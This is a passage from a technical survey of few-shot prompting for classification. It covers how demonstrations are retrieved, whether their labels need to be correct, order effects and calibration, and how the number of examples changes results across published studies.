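With k = 3, the top three rows go into the prompt. The layout below is close to the Banking77 layout in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026).

```
Choose an intent for the last message from this list: (all 77 intents)

Message: Why was I charged for using an ATM?
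Intent: cash withdrawal charge
Message: Do withdrawals cost anything?
Intent: cash withdrawal charge
Message: The cash machine refused my card
Intent: declined cash withdrawal
Message: The machine took an extra £2 when I got cash out.
Intent:
```

Two of the three demonstrations have the right intent, and the third has one that a model could easily confuse with it. The customer never used the words "charge" or "ATM", so a search for shared words would have done worse.

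Retrieving examples similar to the test input improved GPT-3's scores on most of the tasks that Liu and colleagues tried. On IMDB, a set of long film reviews, GPT-3 averaged 87.95 per cent with three random demonstrations from SST-2 and scored 91.99 with three retrieved ones. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, retrieval raised the score from 28.6 to 41.6, while reordering the retrieved examples changed it by about a point. The results also depended on the encoder used to find similar examples. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 59.2 with random examples, 57.5 with examples retrieved by a general-purpose encoder, and 62.4 when that encoder was further trained to judge whether sentences are similar.

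Liu and colleagues also tested retrieval without GPT-3 by taking a majority vote over the labels of the retrieved examples. On IMDB with the general-purpose encoder, voting scored 50.2 per cent, about chance, so nearly all of the accuracy above chance came from GPT-3. With an encoder already fine-tuned on SST-2, voting scored 92.46 and GPT-3 scored 93.43, so GPT-3 added about one point to an already trained sentiment classifier.

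### Training the retriever

Two messages can be similar in meaning without one being a useful example for the other. Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, trained a retriever on usefulness itself. For each labelled pair (x, y) in the training set, a word-matching search called BM25 fetches 50 other pairs with similar outputs. A language model then scores each candidate e by how probable it makes the correct output:

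s(e) = P(y | e, x)

The five best candidates serve as positive examples and the five worst as negative ones. Training adjusts two BERT encoders, one for inputs and one for candidate examples, so that an input's vector is more similar to those of useful examples than to those of useless ones. Retrieval then works as in the bank example.

The tasks required the model to turn a request into a formal query. On MTOP, a set of voice-assistant commands, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo got 7.3 per cent exactly right with random demonstrations, 48.7 per cent with demonstrations chosen by an off-the-shelf sentence encoder, 52.9 per cent with BM25 and 64.2 per cent with the trained retriever. The same retriever, trained on GPT-Neo's scores, raised GPT-3 from 7.6 to 62.6 per cent. Most of the gain seems to come from showing the model a query with the right structure. In 84.5 per cent of GPT-Neo's answers,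 the structure matched one of the demonstrations, and 71.6 per cent of those answers were correct, compared with 23.4 per cent of answers with a new structure.

### Choosing for variety

Nearest neighbours can be near-copies of one another, like the top two rows of the bank table. Selection for diversity instead looks for examples that differ. *Are Large Language Models Good In-context Learners for Financial Sentiment Analysis?* (2025) describes one version, which picks the examples whose vectors are farthest apart. If the first pick from the bank pool is the ATM charge, the second is the missing card, the message least like it, with a cosine of 0. The third is the refused card, because its closest match among the first two, at 0.60, is weaker than any other remaining message's. The prompt now covers three intents instead of two, but only one demonstration has the customer's intent. The same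 three examples can serve every customer, though, so the provider can process them once and reuse the result.

Some methods select examples for both label balance and similarity to the input. The system in *An Effective Spoken Language Understanding Approach Leveraging Query-Adaptive Intent Detection* (2026) first picks five candidate intents for a message, then retrieves five examples from those intents only. In *Multilingual Few-Shot Learning via Language Model Retrieval*, Winata, Huang and colleagues (2023) took the nearest few examples under each label.

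### What demonstrations supply

All of these methods treat the labels on the examples as correct. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, asked how much that matters. They separated four things that a set of demonstrations can supply:

- The label set: the answers are "positive" and "negative", rather than "good" and "bad" or a number of stars.
- The format: a review, an arrow, then one word.
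- The style of the inputs: short, opinionated sentences about films.
- The mapping: which kind of review gets which label.

Of the things a demonstration conveys, only the mapping from inputs to labels depends on correct labels. "Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations" (Min et al., 2022) tests how much this mapping matters by replacing the label on each of 16 demonstrations with one picked at random from the label set. The paper covers six models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, with two scoring methods each, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Compared with correct labels, random labels nearly always lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

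Damaging the other parts usually did more harm. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points with the ordinary readout. Showing only the inputs or only the labels was about as bad as giving no demonstrations, or worse. The label set also had a strong effect in Ming Liu's later experiments. When the eight demonstrations used nonsense labels such as "foo", "vex" and "orb", models put 42 to 67 per cent of their probability on the nonsense words and less than 0.2 per cent on "dog", the correct answer.

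Random labels are a mild form of corruption because, with two possible labels, about half are right by chance. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification, although it still did better than with no demonstrations. They also note that some of their models barely beat guessing on many of the classification datasets. Bad labels can't hurt these models much, so including these results in the average makes labels look less important. On one financial dataset, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points.

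### When the labels have to be right

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, a direct reply to Min and colleagues, looks at 17 datasets one at a time, using GPT-J and the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX. It fits a straight line to the results,

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of demonstrations with correct labels)

and calls β₁ the sensitivity. In its own set-up the overall value reached 0.309, so making every label wrong would cost about 31 points. Individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero, where wrong labels helped a little, to 0.815 on a hate-speech dataset. GPT-J's accuracy there differed by 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels.

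Some of the disagreement is about the readout. Min and colleagues' main results use a "channel" readout, which scores the probability of the review given the label instead of the label given the review. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* finds this less sensitive to wrong labels than the usual readout. Part of the 80-point gap may also be an artefact, because making every label wrong in an unbalanced set changes which label is most common. With balanced demonstrations on the unbalanced datasets, the sensitivity was still 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J. Sensitivity rose with model size up to about 6 billion weights, then levelled off. A more detailed task description reduced sensitivity.

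Other researchers have flipped every label, so that the demonstrations consistently teach the wrong rule, and scored the answers against the true labels. On a two-label task, a model that ignores the demonstrations keeps its score, one that follows them perfectly scores close to zero, and one whose answers become random scores near 50%. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, did this with models from OpenAI and Google, and Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, did it with eight open models, including Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

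| Model and task | Correct labels | Every label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-davinci-002, average of six two-label tasks | 90.3% | 22.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, film sentiment (SST-2) | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, news topics (AG News, four labels) | 85.6% | 43.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, spotting duplicate questions | 78.4% | 71.6% |

When Jerry Wei and colleagues flipped the labels in the prompt's examples, the large OpenAI model mostly learned the flipped rule. The small models' scores barely changed, which suggests that they relied on the usual meanings of "positive" and "negative". Instruction tuning made models rely more on those meanings. Google's PaLM scored as low as 31 per cent with flipped labels, but its instruction-tuned version never scored below chance. When the labels were "foo" and "bar", which carry no sentiment, the small models' scores fell the most.

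Llama-3.1-8B scored 47.4 per cent on film sentiment, which is close to chance. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot flip their labels, citing an "override rate" of zero. But that rate is zero by definition, because it counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite. The accuracies are the real evidence, and they are mixed. On duplicate questions, demonstrations with entirely wrong labels raised the model's accuracy by 31 points from the 40.6 per cent it scored with no demonstrations.

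There is also no clear size below which models can't learn flipped labels. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), all the models tested, including two with 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights, learned them on tasks that involved understanding a given text. But in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), prompting alone performed badly with flipped labels on yes/no tasks, and fine-tuning did much better.

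Correct labels may matter most when the label's name doesn't settle the answer, which would help explain these results. A pretrained model already connects praise with "positive", so for film reviews the demonstrations mainly have to show the format. But whether a complaint about a £2 fee belongs under "card payment fee" or "top-up by card charge" depends on the bank's own conventions, which the model can learn only from a description or from correctly labelled examples. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu and Peng (2026) altered the inputs of demonstrations while keeping each one a correct example of the task, and found that accuracy could still drop substantially, especially with smaller models and harder tasks.

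### Retrieved examples on fine-grained tasks

Retrieving examples should help on fine-grained tasks, which have dozens of similar labels, and recent evidence mostly supports this. *Bridging Zero-Shot and Fine-Tuned Performance in Text Classification through Retrieval-Augmented Prompting* (Khrapunova, 2025) compared prompts for GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3 on AG News and Banking77. Without demonstrations, the models trailed fine-tuned encoders by about 10 to 25 points, with the larger gap on Banking77. Retrieved examples consistently helped, most on Banking77, and with them GPT-4o slightly outperformed the best encoder.

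Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, compared retrieved and random examples on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On TREC, which sorts questions into 50 types, retrieved examples did better, but their score hardly changed between 50 and 200 demonstrations while the random score kept rising. On the three other datasets, covering inference between sentences, mathematics and the choice of software tools, random examples came close to retrieved ones as the prompt grew. Most of the benefit of retrieval comes from the nearest 20 or so examples, and the 150th nearest may not be very similar to the input. Golchin and colleagues therefore used 20 retrieved examples and filled the rest of the prompt with a fixed set that the provider could cache. This matched or beat the best other method at a much lower cost.

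Adding retrieved examples to a prompt sometimes lowers performance. *Structured Semantic Information Helps Retrieve Better Examples for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies relation extraction, starting from one given example of a relation. Adding the four nearest sentences lowered Qwen3-4B's F1 from 32.4 to 29.5, and adding nine lowered it to 28.2. Qwen3-14B changed little, scoring 42.9 with the given example alone, 43.4 with four additions and 41.8 with nine. The baseline is the single given example, so these results don't show that random additions would have done better. A hybrid search did help the smaller model, raising its F1 to 36.0 with nine additions.

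Results from Winata and colleagues suggest that choosing the nearest examples sometimes does worse because similar texts can have different labels. On their intent and question-type datasets the nearest examples beat random ones, but on SST-2 the farthest examples beat the nearest. Questions that look alike tend to have the same type (the nearest match for "What continent is Argentina on?" was the same question about Bolivia), while two film reviews can share most of their words and still disagree about the film. A quick check before building a retriever is to see how often an example's nearest neighbours share its label.

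Winata and colleagues also found test items duplicated in the training sets of all five datasets, and had to remove them from the training sets. Otherwise, a nearest-neighbour search would find the duplicate every time and put the test item in the prompt with its answer, which a random draw would rarely do.

### The labelled pool behind the prompt

Banking77 has 10,003 training messages and 3,080 test messages (*DeepOpen*, 2026). If a system retrieves eight training messages as demonstrations for each test message, its developers can fairly call the prompt 8-shot. But the system searches all 10,003 labelled messages, about 130 per intent, so its label budget is 10,003, compared with eight for a fixed 8-shot prompt.

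Pools of this size are normal in research on selection. *UCS* (2026) describes choosing ten examples per query from pools of 10,003 to 15,000 labelled messages, and one of the pools in *Meta-Sel* (2026) has 20,382. Rubin and colleagues used between 16,000 and 44,000 labelled pairs, both to train the retriever and as the pool it searched. When Liu and colleagues enlarged the Natural Questions pool from 1,000 to 70,000 examples and kept 64 in each prompt, scores with retrieved examples rose, while the score with random examples hardly changed.

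Retrieval doesn't require a fully labelled pool, because an embedding search compares only the inputs. A bank could store 10,003 unlabelled messages and label only the eight that a search returns for each customer. But 3,080 test messages need 24,640 demonstrations, including repeats, so a large part of the pool could end up labelled anyway, and each customer would have to wait for the labelling. A trained retriever, or one that takes the nearest examples under each label, needs the labels before it can search. Choosing a fixed, varied set is cheaper, because the bank can use the embeddings to pick 100 dissimilar messages and pay to label only those.

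## The order of the examples

Four demonstrations can go into a prompt in 24 different orders. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao et al., 2021) tested every order of ten sets of four film-review sentences from SST-2 on the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3 per cent, barely better than guessing, to 93.4 per cent, close to the best results on the task. With just two demonstrations, accuracy was 88.5 per cent when a negative review of a Disney sequel came before a positive review of a quiet independent film, and 51.3 per cent when the order was reversed.

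### Three biases

Zhao and colleagues traced these swings to three biases, each of which favours some answers regardless of the input.

Majority label bias is a model's tendency to give the answer that appears most often in the prompt, which explains why adding a first example can lower accuracy. On DBPedia, which sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 topics, the small GPT-3's accuracy fell from 36.0 per cent with no examples to 25.9 per cent with one, because it often repeated the only label in the prompt. On LAMA, a set of factual prompts such as "Obama was born in", 50.2 per cent of its answers repeated one of the four example answers, when the correct rate was 24.7 per cent.

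Recency bias is a model's tendency to favour answers near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh the tendency to favour the most common answer. After three positive reviews followed by one negative, the model labelled nearly 90 per cent of a balanced test set negative. On LAMA, it over-predicted the answers of the first two examples by about 8 points each, the third by 14.3 and the fourth by 16.1.

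Common token bias is a model's tendency to predict words that are frequent in its pretraining text. With no demonstrations, GPT-3 predicted "book" on DBPedia 11 times as often as "artist", though the two classes are the same size. This bias does not depend on the order of the examples, but it adds to the other two.

### Contextual calibration

The combined effect is usually that the model gives one label too much probability on every input. For one SST-2 prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 would have been right 94 per cent of the time if it had answered "positive" only when that label's probability was above 0.68, instead of 0.5. Finding that threshold normally takes labelled data, but contextual calibration estimates it from the prompt alone, by running the prompt on an input with no content to judge.

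Write p for the list of label probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. A standard correction is

q = softmax(Wp + b)

where W is a matrix and b a list of offsets. Zhao and colleagues set b to zero and let W do no more than multiply each label's probability by a number of its own. To fix those numbers, they required that a content-free input, with label probabilities p_cf, should score the same for every label. The multiplier for label ℓ must then be 1 / p_cf(ℓ). The softmax doesn't change which label comes first, so the corrected answer is

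ŷ = argmax p(ℓ | x) / p_cf(ℓ)

In their example, the prompt has two demonstrations, "Subpar acting" (negative) and "Beautiful film" (positive), followed by "N/A" in place of a review. GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8 per cent chance of being positive. If a real review then scores 55 per cent positive, the corrected scores are 0.55 / 0.618 = 0.89 for positive and 0.45 / 0.382 = 1.18 for negative, so the answer becomes negative. With two labels, the correction is the same as raising the threshold for a positive answer from 50 to 61.8 per cent.

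Like Holtzman and colleagues' fix for surface-form competition, the formula divides by a baseline. In contextual calibration, the baseline comes from the whole prompt, including the demonstrations, so it changes when their labels or order change. Despite its name, the method doesn't aim to reduce calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.

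Zhao and colleagues averaged over three content-free inputs: "N/A", an empty string and the marker that stands for a hidden word. The choice of input affected accuracy somewhat. On SST-2 with one demonstration, accuracy was 66.5 per cent without correction, 69.1 with "the" as the content-free input and 79.3 with a string of random letters.

Calibration produced large gains where the uncorrected model was poor. With four demonstrations, it raised the small GPT-3's accuracy on SST-2 from 59.1 to 79.9 per cent. It raised the full-size model's accuracy on AG News from 61.0 to 85.9 per cent, and the standard deviation of accuracy across sets of examples fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. On SST-2 with eight demonstrations, the full-size model scored 95.6 per cent without calibration and 95.3 with it.

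Later models gained much less from contextual calibration. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) tested ten models of 7 to 40 billion parameters on 279 classification tasks and found little or no improvement. Calibration often made instruction-tuned models worse, perhaps because they rarely see inputs like "N/A" in training. Reif and Schwartz's alternative uses only the labels already in the prompt. It removes each demonstration in turn, has the model label it using the others, and averages the resulting probabilities, with equal weight for each true label, to get the baseline. With 8 or 16 demonstrations, this clearly beat contextual calibration and came close to the accuracy of a LoRA adapter trained on 16 examples.

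All these corrections need label probabilities, so a system that parses a written reply can't use them directly. Long labels are also a problem. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a single token cannot distinguish Banking77 labels such as "card arrival" and "card delivery estimate", and calibrates on the whole label instead. A system that retrieves new demonstrations for every input also needs a new baseline each time, a requirement that *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) calls potentially prohibitive.

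### Choosing an order without labels

Calibration corrects the model's output without changing the order of the examples. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found that calibrating GPT-2 raised its accuracy a great deal, but accuracy still varied widely with the order. They looked for a way to pick a good order instead.

The best order of examples differs from model to model, so each model needs its own search. Lu and colleagues ranked the six possible patterns of two positive and two negative examples for each of several GPT models, and the rankings looked random from one model to the next. These results don't support the simple rule suggested by recency bias, which is to mix the labels and avoid ending on a run of one kind. Rankings of all 24 orders were no more consistent. The correlation between the small and full-size versions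 of GPT-3 was only 0.05, and one order scored 88.7 per cent on a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights but 51.6 per cent on one with 0.8 billion.

The obvious search is to score every order on a development set, but that takes extra labels. Lu and colleagues noticed that most bad orders fail in the same way, with the model giving nearly every input the same label. Unlabelled inputs are enough to detect this, and a language model can write them:

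1. Put the four demonstrations into the prompt in each of the 24 orders.
2. Let the model continue each prompt, so that it writes new reviews with labels in the same format.
3. Discard the labels, which may be wrong, and pool the reviews.
4. Use each of the 24 prompts to label every review in the pool.
5. Score each order by how evenly its answers are spread, and keep the best four.

The score in the last step, GlobalE, is the entropy of the predicted labels:

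GlobalE = −Σ p_v log p_v

where p_v is the share of the pool that received label v. Suppose the pool has 24 reviews. An order that labels 12 positive and 12 negative scores 0.69, one that splits them 22 to 2 scores 0.29, and one that calls them all positive scores 0. A second measure, LocalE, averages the entropy of the probabilities for each single review, which penalises orders that make the model very confident about everything. GlobalE assumes that the invented reviews are split about evenly between the labels, which is reasonable when the demonstrations are.

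Over 11 classification tasks and six models, GlobalE improved accuracy by an average of 13 per cent in relative terms and LocalE by 9.6 per cent. On SST-2, the largest GPT-2 went from 66.8 to 81.8 per cent, while the four best orders, picked with the true labels, averaged 86.1. Using two of the four examples as demonstrations and the other two as a development set reached only 71.4. For the full-size GPT-3, the average gain across the 11 tasks was about one percentage point, most of it from two tasks where accuracy had varied a lot between orders.

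### Comparing order with selection

Most work on demonstrations since then has focused on which examples to use rather than how to order them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested whether this focus is justified. For each task, they drew 10 sets of demonstrations and ran each set in 10 orders on the same 500 test items, which gives a grid of 100 accuracies with a row for each set and a column for each order. To make the columns comparable across sets, they first sorted each set by label, then alphabetically, and applied the same 10 reshufflings to all of them.

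They then computed two averages:

order sensitivity = the standard deviation within each row, averaged over the rows

selection sensitivity = the standard deviation within each column, averaged over the columns

A small invented grid, with accuracies in per cent, shows the calculation.

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 75 | 77 | 79 | 2 |
| Set B | 78 | 80 | 82 | 2 |
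| Set C | 81 | 83 | 85 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 3 | 3 | |

Order sensitivity is 2 points and selection sensitivity is 3, so here changing the examples matters 1.5 times as much as reordering them.

Li and colleagues compared the effect of choosing different examples with the effect of reordering the same ones. They tested 15 models, from 0.5 billion parameters up to Google's Gemma-3 27B, plus OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, whose size is not public. The tasks were five classification or multiple-choice datasets and two sets of mathematics problems. Averaged across all models and tasks, selection sensitivity was 2.25 percentage points of accuracy and order sensitivity was 1.97, so choosing different examples changed the score only about 14 per cent more than reordering them.

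| Model | Order (points) | Selection (points) | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.19 | 1.55 | 1.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.77 | 3.93 | 1.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 3.62 | 3.64 | 1.01 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.57 | 2.62 | 1.67 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.34 | 1.98 | 0.85 |

GPT-5 nano was more sensitive to the order of the examples than to their selection. Li and colleagues describe it as apparently the most order-sensitive model they tried, but that is true only of the ratio of selection sensitivity to order sensitivity. Reordering the examples changed several other models' scores by more points. GPT-5 nano's low ratio comes mainly from AG News, DBPedia and the MATH problems. On the other four tasks, the two sensitivities were almost equal.

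The largest effect in the study was for Llama-3.1-8B on DBPedia, with an order sensitivity of 8.8 points. Its average accuracy was 32.6 per cent, and an order chosen on development data raised it to 63.7. Since a Llama model less than half its size averaged 77.9 on the same task, something other than order was probably wrong, such as the format of the replies or how the program parsed them.

Selection here means a random draw, with two examples of each label in the classification tasks, so the finding is that shuffling the examples matters about as much as drawing new ones at random. This doesn't show that order matters as much as retrieving examples similar to the test input, which has raised some scores by ten points or more.

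Li and colleagues could usually find a good order by trying up to 128 orders on labelled development data, and about 250 development items were enough. But the good orders did not transfer between datasets. The best order for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, averaged 14.5 per cent on MATH, against 14.8 for a random order and 18.8 for MATH's own best order. The best order for MATH scored 40.0 per cent on GSM8K, the same as the random average, against 43.9 for GSM8K's own best. This is not very surprising, because an "order" in this test is a reshuffling of an alphabetical list, such as "fifth, first, eighth", and the fifth problem in one dataset has nothing in common with the fifth in another. A fairer test would use classification tasks, where the standard sorting groups examples by label, so a reshuffling also determines the pattern of labels. Li and colleagues report transfer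 results only for the two mathematics sets.

### Whether sensitivity has fallen

The 39-point swing from 2021 and the two-point sensitivity from 2025 are different statistics, so they can't be compared directly to measure improvement. The first is the gap between the best and worst order, while the second is a standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average. In the invented grid above, the order sensitivity is 2 points, while the gap between the best and worst cells is 10.

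The gap between the best and worst orders also grows with the number of orders tried. If accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 24 orders will be about 3.9 standard deviations apart on average. A standard deviation of two points therefore implies a gap of about 8 points, and a gap of 39 implies a standard deviation of about 10. Lu and colleagues report 10.7 for the same small GPT-3 on SST-2, although their figure includes variation from the choice of examples as well as their order. The 2021 range is also an extreme case, which Zhao and colleagues chose to show how large the gap could get, while Li and colleagues' figure is an average over 105 model-task pairs.

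It is fairer to compare standard deviations on the two datasets that Lu and colleagues share with Li and colleagues.

| Standard deviation, in points | AG News | DBPedia |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2.7B (2021) | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-3, 175B (2021) | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Average of 15 models (2025) | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B (2025) | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 nano (2025) | 3.8 | 6.1 |

The comparison is still rough because the 2021 prompts contained far fewer demonstrations, but these figures show no general decline in sensitivity to order. The extreme 2021 result came from a small model without instruction tuning, and the full-size GPT-3 already had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points on SST-2. Its standard deviation was 7.3 points on Subj, which separates subjective sentences from objective ones, so the task mattered at least as much as the model.

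There is better evidence that the biases behind the swings have weakened. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of open models, tested every unbalanced mix of four SST-2 examples and found that larger and instruction-tuned models followed the majority label less. Reif and Schwartz gave models eight demonstrations on 197 two-label tasks, and label imbalance made little difference unless at least seven of the eight had the same label.

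Recency bias may persist inside models whose outputs no longer show it. Attention heads are the parts of a network that bring information forward from earlier in the prompt. In the models that *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examines, the heads that carry information from the demonstrations give more weight to later positions, enough to multiply a label's odds by 1.6 to 2.3 from the first position to the last. Other heads cancel this effect, and reshuffling twelve demonstrations leaves the average margin between labels unchanged, though the margin on a single prompt can still change.

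Some current uses of few-shot prompts are still sensitive to the choice of demonstrations. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) used Llama-3.1-8B to judge whether answers to questions about videos were correct, with four demonstrations in a fixed order. In one dataset, the judge accepted 86.0 per cent of the answers when three of the four demonstrations were marked "yes", and 58.0 per cent when three were marked "no". People accepted 56.5 per cent. The demonstrations biased the judge only towards "yes", perhaps because it already leaned that way. The size of the effect is uncertain because there was only one "yes"-heavy set, and it also had a different mix of question types.

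Order seems to matter more when the demonstrations contain worked reasoning. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* ran the same examples in five random orders and found little variation on classification. Variation was larger on reasoning tasks, and the paper reports that it grew with the number of examples. Its repeat of the experiment did not consistently show this growth. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved 22 to 33 per cent of geometry problems, had standard deviations of 3.6 points with 16 examples, 8.1 with 32 and 6.3 with 90. Qwen3-14B stayed below one point on number theory however many examples it had. The paper also proposes turning each worked solution into a vector and ordering the solutions so that the path from one to the next bends as little as possible. This method gained up to 5.42 points on a mathematics task with 64 demonstrations.

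### Learning which orders work

Trying every order is possible with four examples but not with many, since eight examples have 40,320 orders and sixteen have about 21 trillion. *PLR* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) searches the orders by learning a probability distribution over them, so that the orders it tries later resemble the earlier ones that worked.

The distribution is the Plackett–Luce model, an old way of describing rankings. Each example i has a score θ_i. The model draws the first example with probability proportional to exp(θ_i), then draws each later one in the same way from those that remain. Suppose exp(θ) is 3 for example A, 2 for B and 1 for C. The order A, B, C has a probability of 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3, while C, B, A has a probability of 1/6 × 2/5 = 1/15.

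All scores start equal, so every order is equally likely. In each of 15 rounds, the program draws 15 orders, measures the accuracy of each on labelled data, keeps the best fifth, and adjusts the scores to make those orders more probable. It then draws ten orders from the final distribution and returns the one that does best on a separate labelled set. One set of scores can represent only whether an example belongs early or late, not that B works well directly after A, so Batorski and Swoboda also try a mixture of four distributions.

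They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on five classification tasks, with between 4 and 32 demonstrations. The table gives average accuracy with 16.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 73.4% | 73.5% |
| GlobalE | 73.4% | 74.7% |
| Best of the same number of random orders | 74.7% | 77.0% |
| Plackett–Luce, mixture of four | 76.5% | 78.7% |

Across all prompt sizes, the mixture beat the original order by 2.5 to 5.2 points. Random search with the same labelled data achieved much of that gain. The mixture beat random search by 0.2 to 1.9 points, with the smallest lead at four examples, which have only 24 possible orders. The gains also depended heavily on the task. Qwen2.5-7B rose only from 91.75 to 91.79 per cent on film reviews with 16 examples, but from 76.6 to 85.2 on Subj. The method also works on tasks without a fixed list of labels. On GSM8K with four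 examples, it raised Qwen2.5-7B from 35.5 to 40.9 per cent, while random search reached 36.1.

Batorski and Swoboda describe GlobalE as choosing orders that make the model consistently confident, but Lu and colleagues' 2021 version chooses orders whose answers are evenly spread over the labels. If Batorski and Swoboda's program follows their description, GlobalE's poor result in the table doesn't show how well the 2021 method works.

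The Plackett–Luce search used 1,000 labelled items per task, 800 to update the distribution and 200 to make the final choice. Choosing a prompt with 16 demonstrations therefore took more than 60 times as many labels as the prompt contained.

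## How many examples to give

A trained classifier nearly always improves with more labelled data, as naive Bayes did in Chang and colleagues' newsgroup tests. A prompted model may not, because another example adds text to the prompt without changing the model's weights. That text may give the model information it needs, or it may mislead it. The small GPT-3 model that Zhao and colleagues tested, for instance, got worse at classifying encyclopedia entries with one example than with none. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 range from no examples to about a thousand, and few show steady improvement as examples are added.

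### None to eight

In the experiment with the parser problem described earlier, Dwivedi and Soni tested five models on the same 200 AG News articles with six different numbers of demonstrations. The macro-F1 scores below use the corrected parser for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
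| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

Llama 3.1 8B's rise with one example and its collapse with eight are far too large to be noise from a 200-article test. The gains for Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini could well be noise. Dwivedi and Soni estimate that confirming a gain of 0.04 would take at least 700 articles.

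The score of 0.525 with no examples depends heavily on the prompt. In *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.809 on AG News with a zero-shot prompt that included a template for the reply. So the model could already do the task, and the first demonstration mostly showed it how to answer, which is also how Dwivedi and Soni interpret the jump.

Their other explanations are less convincing. They sort the five models into four types of behaviour and attribute each to something inside the model. They suggest that Llama 3.3 70B starts to reason about the examples instead of labelling the article, and that eight examples are more than Llama 3.1 8B can handle. But eight AG News articles come to only about 300 words. In *AdapShot*, Ou, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B 256 examples in a prompt and got 76 per cent on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

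How Dwivedi and Soni built the prompts may explain more. AG News has four labels, so a prompt with one, two or three examples leaves out at least one, and models tend to repeat the labels used in the examples. Llama 3.3 70B did worst with one, two and three examples and partly recovered with five, the smallest number tested that could cover every label. This doesn't explain the results for Llama 4 Scout, which did as badly with eight examples as with one.

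Dwivedi and Soni also sorted the examples by class, so a balanced eight-example prompt ends with two examples of the same label. Recency bias could push a model towards that label. In Li and colleagues' tests, shuffling typically changed Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by only a few points, so order is unlikely to explain a fall of about 30 points, although sorting by class differs from shuffling at random. Dwivedi and Soni tried one prompt for each number of examples, and their confidence intervals reflect only the choice of test articles, so their results can't separate the effect of the number of examples from that of their order or content. Testing several sets of eight examples in mixed orders would help to separate these effects.

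### Which models and tasks gain

Guo and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B on five classification tasks, with either no examples or four in the prompt. The table gives the models' macro-F1 scores, in per cent, when they answered directly.

| Task | Labels | GPT-5.2, none | GPT-5.2, four | Qwen3-8B, none | Qwen3-8B, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 4 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 78.3 | 86.0 |
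| Question types (TREC) | 6 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 81.8 | 78.3 |
| Film sentiment (SST-2) | 2 | 95.3 | 96.0 | 92.9 | 93.8 |
| Irony in tweets | 2 | 85.9 | 86.7 | 44.0 | 60.7 |
| Sarcasm in tweets | 2 | 75.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 42.3 |

GPT-5.2 gained about a point or less on every task. Qwen3-8B gained most on irony and sarcasm, which Guo and colleagues class as subjective, but it started from very low scores. Its accuracy on sarcasm was 32.1 per cent with no examples and 43.9 per cent with four, both below chance. On irony, an instruction to reason step by step helped more than the examples did, raising its macro-F1 from 44.0 to 66.1. Combining the instruction with examples raised it to 78.2.

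The exception is TREC, where four examples lowered Qwen3-8B's score. Four examples can't cover TREC's six question types, so this may be the same problem as with the short AG News prompts. But when the model reasoned first, four examples raised its TREC score from 76.0 to 85.9, so missing labels are not always harmful.

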